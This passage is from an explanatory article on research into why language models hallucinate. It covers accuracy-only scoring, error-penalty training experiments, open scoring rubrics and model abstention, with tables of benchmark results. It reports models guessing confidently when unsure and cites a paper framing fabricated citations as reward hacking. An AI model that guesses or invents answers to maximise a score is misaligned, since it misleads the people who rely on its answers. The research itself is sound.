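The proof shows how to maximise an accuracy score, but it does not show that rankings cause models to guess. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala, one of the four researchers, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

Some errors arise before anyone ranks a model, during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model can act as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that a well-calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and false statements. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If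 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely make mistakes about countries' capitals, which appear many times. Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not fully worked because of how benchmarks are scored.

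Accuracy scoring could encourage guessing if developers use it as the reward in training or use benchmark results to choose which version of a model to release.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. Every copy was allowed to say "I don't know". With no penalty, the model almost never said this and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5 points, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. With a penalty of 20 points, it declined every puzzle.

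The copy trained without a penalty also had slightly different training settings, so the penalty may not explain all of the difference between it and the other copies. But a larger model trained on competition mathematics showed a similar pattern. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but also reduced its right answers from about 89% to 63%. These experiments are good evidence that rewarding only correct answers in training can produce a model that guesses.

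The evidence about public rankings is much weaker. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so a developer can accept a lower accuracy score to reduce errors. According to Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates, leading models in late 2026 also differed widely in how often they guessed when they didn't know the answer. Their developers compete in the same accuracy rankings, so the rankings can't explain that difference.

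*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering without separating the two empirically. The SimpleQA results partly separate them, because GPT-5-mini's errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7% when only the instruction changed. This shows that an instruction can strongly affect guessing, but it doesn't explain why o4-mini guessed without one.

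Some errors don't look like guesses. Midwest Frontier AI's blog post *Hallucination Scoring & Old AP Test Scoring* objects that the theory doesn't seem to explain why models sometimes have the correct source and still summarise it wrongly. The objection is sound, because a penalty can only discourage an answer that the model has some reason to doubt. Kalai and colleagues also attribute certain errors to other causes. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it replied 2 or 3. They suggest this is partly because models process text in chunks, not letter by letter.

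### Telling the model how errors will count

Earlier tests usually applied error penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, if each error loses a point, the question includes an instruction to abstain when an answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. If errors carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess.

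Their main argument for stating the penalty is that no single threshold suits every use. A model can lose points on a benchmark that hides its penalty by being more or less cautious than the designer happened to want. When the penalty is stated, one model can in principle do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers.

They tested the idea in February 2026 with four models and the same SimpleQA questions. They also wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. In the method they chose, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows each model's average score without this check and then with it.

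| Model | Rule not stated, L = 0 | Rule not stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

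The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but it also reduces wrong answers, whose share is the difference between the first two columns. Per 100 questions, Gemini gave 10 fewer right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones with the check, while GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones. The check is therefore worthwhile for Gemini if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point, and for GPT-5 if it is more than about a quarter of a point.

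When the question stated the rule, the check raised every score, including those with no penalty. Abstaining made no sense without a penalty, so Kalai and colleagues instead asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. The small gains in the no-penalty column come from this choice rather than from abstaining.

The check also helped every model when each error lost a point but the question didn't include the penalty. A hidden penalty would therefore also encourage developers to adopt the check. The experiment doesn't show that stating the penalty is necessary for this, although the paper presents the results mainly as support for open rubrics.

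Stating the rule improved the models' own decisions. With a penalty of 1 and no check, all four models scored higher when the rule was stated. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The table implies that Gemini would have scored about 0.34 at L = 3 with the check and no stated penalty, so this simple check helped it more at L = 3 than stating the penalty did.

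### Do other models follow a stated rule?

Most other tests have found that models respond weakly to a stated penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models penalties of up to 100 points on mathematics, medicine and science questions. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when more than 10% of their answers were wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Asking the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

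Difficulty with the arithmetic is at most part of the explanation. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave older models a rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so they should always have refused. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the time on hard science questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a plain gamble on the same terms, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. Using separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer also raised scores when the penalty for errors was high, though it usually lowered them when the penalty was low.

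How a prompt presents abstention can matter more than the numbers in it. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told GPT-5 mini that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for abstaining. Under that rule the model should answer only when it is at least 70% sure, but 41.8% of its answers were false. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have raised the threshold above 99%, yet 42.5% of its answers were still false. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points reduced the share to 28.5%, plus or minus 11 percentage points.

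*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that wording also matters when the prompt states a threshold directly. A prompt written for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Some paraphrases of the same prompt worked much better.

A high rate of abstention doesn't prove that a model is following the rule, either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models factual questions with the wording that Kalai and colleagues used. In some runs, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained at thresholds of 50% and 90%.

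| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 90% | With added line, 50% | With added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Average of 12 main versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |

Adding the line made the models far more cautious, but raising the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the 12 main versions abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold, although the rule requires them to abstain more. Someone who tested only the 90% threshold with the added line might have concluded that the models followed the rule very well.

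Moon then showed each model its own answer, told it the chance that the answer was right, and asked whether to give it or abstain under the rule, so the model didn't have to estimate its confidence. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B did better, at 0.46, but as the table shows, it hardly adjusted when it had to judge its own answers.

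Training on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B with thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. The model answered 31% of the questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon asked it to keep its reply to a few words.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kalai and colleagues, whose four models abstained more as the stakes rose. Their models were much larger than Moon's, which may explain why those two sets of results differ. Mohamadi and colleagues also tested large models, but they stated only the penalty, so a model had to work out the threshold. Kalai and colleagues asked only for recalled facts, while Mohamadi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues relied heavily on mathematics and science problems. None of these studies varies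 these factors one at a time. Newer models have replaced the leading ones tested here and may respond differently.

### Objections to the proposal

Stating a threshold helps little if a model misjudges its chance of being right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions tend to be overconfident about their own answers. Open rubrics can at least reveal this overconfidence, as the negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 did.

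A separate program could apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence. When Wang and colleagues did this for penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from −0.537 to −0.087, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models in the comparison improved, but their stated confidence was too high for the rule to work properly, and they all still scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

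Moon corrected for such errors by using questions with known answers to convert each model's confidence signal into a realistic probability. The program then became more cautious as the threshold rose, as it should, answering 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction didn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about less familiar subjects, the program scored worse at the 75% threshold than a program that always abstained.

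Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely specify a penalty, and that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A developer building on a model could put the rule in the model's standing instructions, but the model might then learn to be careful only when told the penalty for an error. An open-rubric score wouldn't measure how it behaves when no penalty is stated.

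*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), by contrast, adopts the proposed penalty but doesn't disclose it to the products being tested. It tests commercial products that answer from documents and deducts 4 points per error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. This measures how the products behave as sold, although a product designed for a different level of risk may lose points for a reasonable choice. Epoch AI's version of SimpleQA Verified follows the proposal in telling models the scoring rule, but it has no penalty.

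The right penalty also depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They suggest stating several thresholds, which could even be arbitrary, since a model told the threshold can adapt to it. Stating the threshold makes each question fair, but someone still has to combine the results into a ranking.

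The choice of scale can change that ranking. Deducting points for errors and giving partial credit for abstaining create the same incentives at any one threshold, but their averages over several thresholds differ. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, answers 20% wrongly and declines 20%, both at L = 1 and at L = 9. With deductions, it scores 0.40 and −1.20, an average of −0.40, which is worse than the 0 earned by declining everything. With the equivalent credit for abstaining, it scores 0.70 and 0.78, an average of 0.74, which is better than the 0.70 earned by declining everything.

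Answers can also fall between right, wrong and "I don't know". A model that can't give the exact date of a birthday may still be able to say that it is in autumn, which could be useful. Kalai and colleagues call their three categories a "false trichotomy" but think it is better than a false choice between right and wrong. They say that a model should, in principle, give the most useful reply that meets the stated threshold. A benchmark whose answer key contains only the exact date may give no credit for "autumn".

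### Penalties in human exams

Kalai and colleagues list several large exams that have penalised wrong answers: India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the American Mathematics Competitions (which achieve the same effect by giving credit for blanks), and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. The instructions for these exams state the rule, so students know when a guess is worthwhile.

The SAT's old penalty was much smaller than most of those proposed for language models. It took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average:

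1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.

The correctness threshold was therefore 20%, compared with 75% for a penalty of 3, so a student who could rule out even one option did better by guessing.

The College Board, which runs the SAT, dropped its deduction for wrong answers in 2016. It said that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question. Under the old rule, students who knew the same amount could get different scores because some were more willing to guess. If two students could each narrow ten questions down to two options, the one who guessed would score 3.75 points more on average than the one who left them blank.

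That is a good reason to avoid a penalty in an exam meant to measure only knowledge, but a weaker one when testing a language model, because people who rely on the model also need to know how readily it guesses.

Zong and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people can make what they report from memory more accurate by leaving out answers they feel unsure about. An exam's instructions can therefore rely on a skill that students already have to some extent, but Moon's small models often failed to apply the rule even when the prompt gave them the probability of being right.
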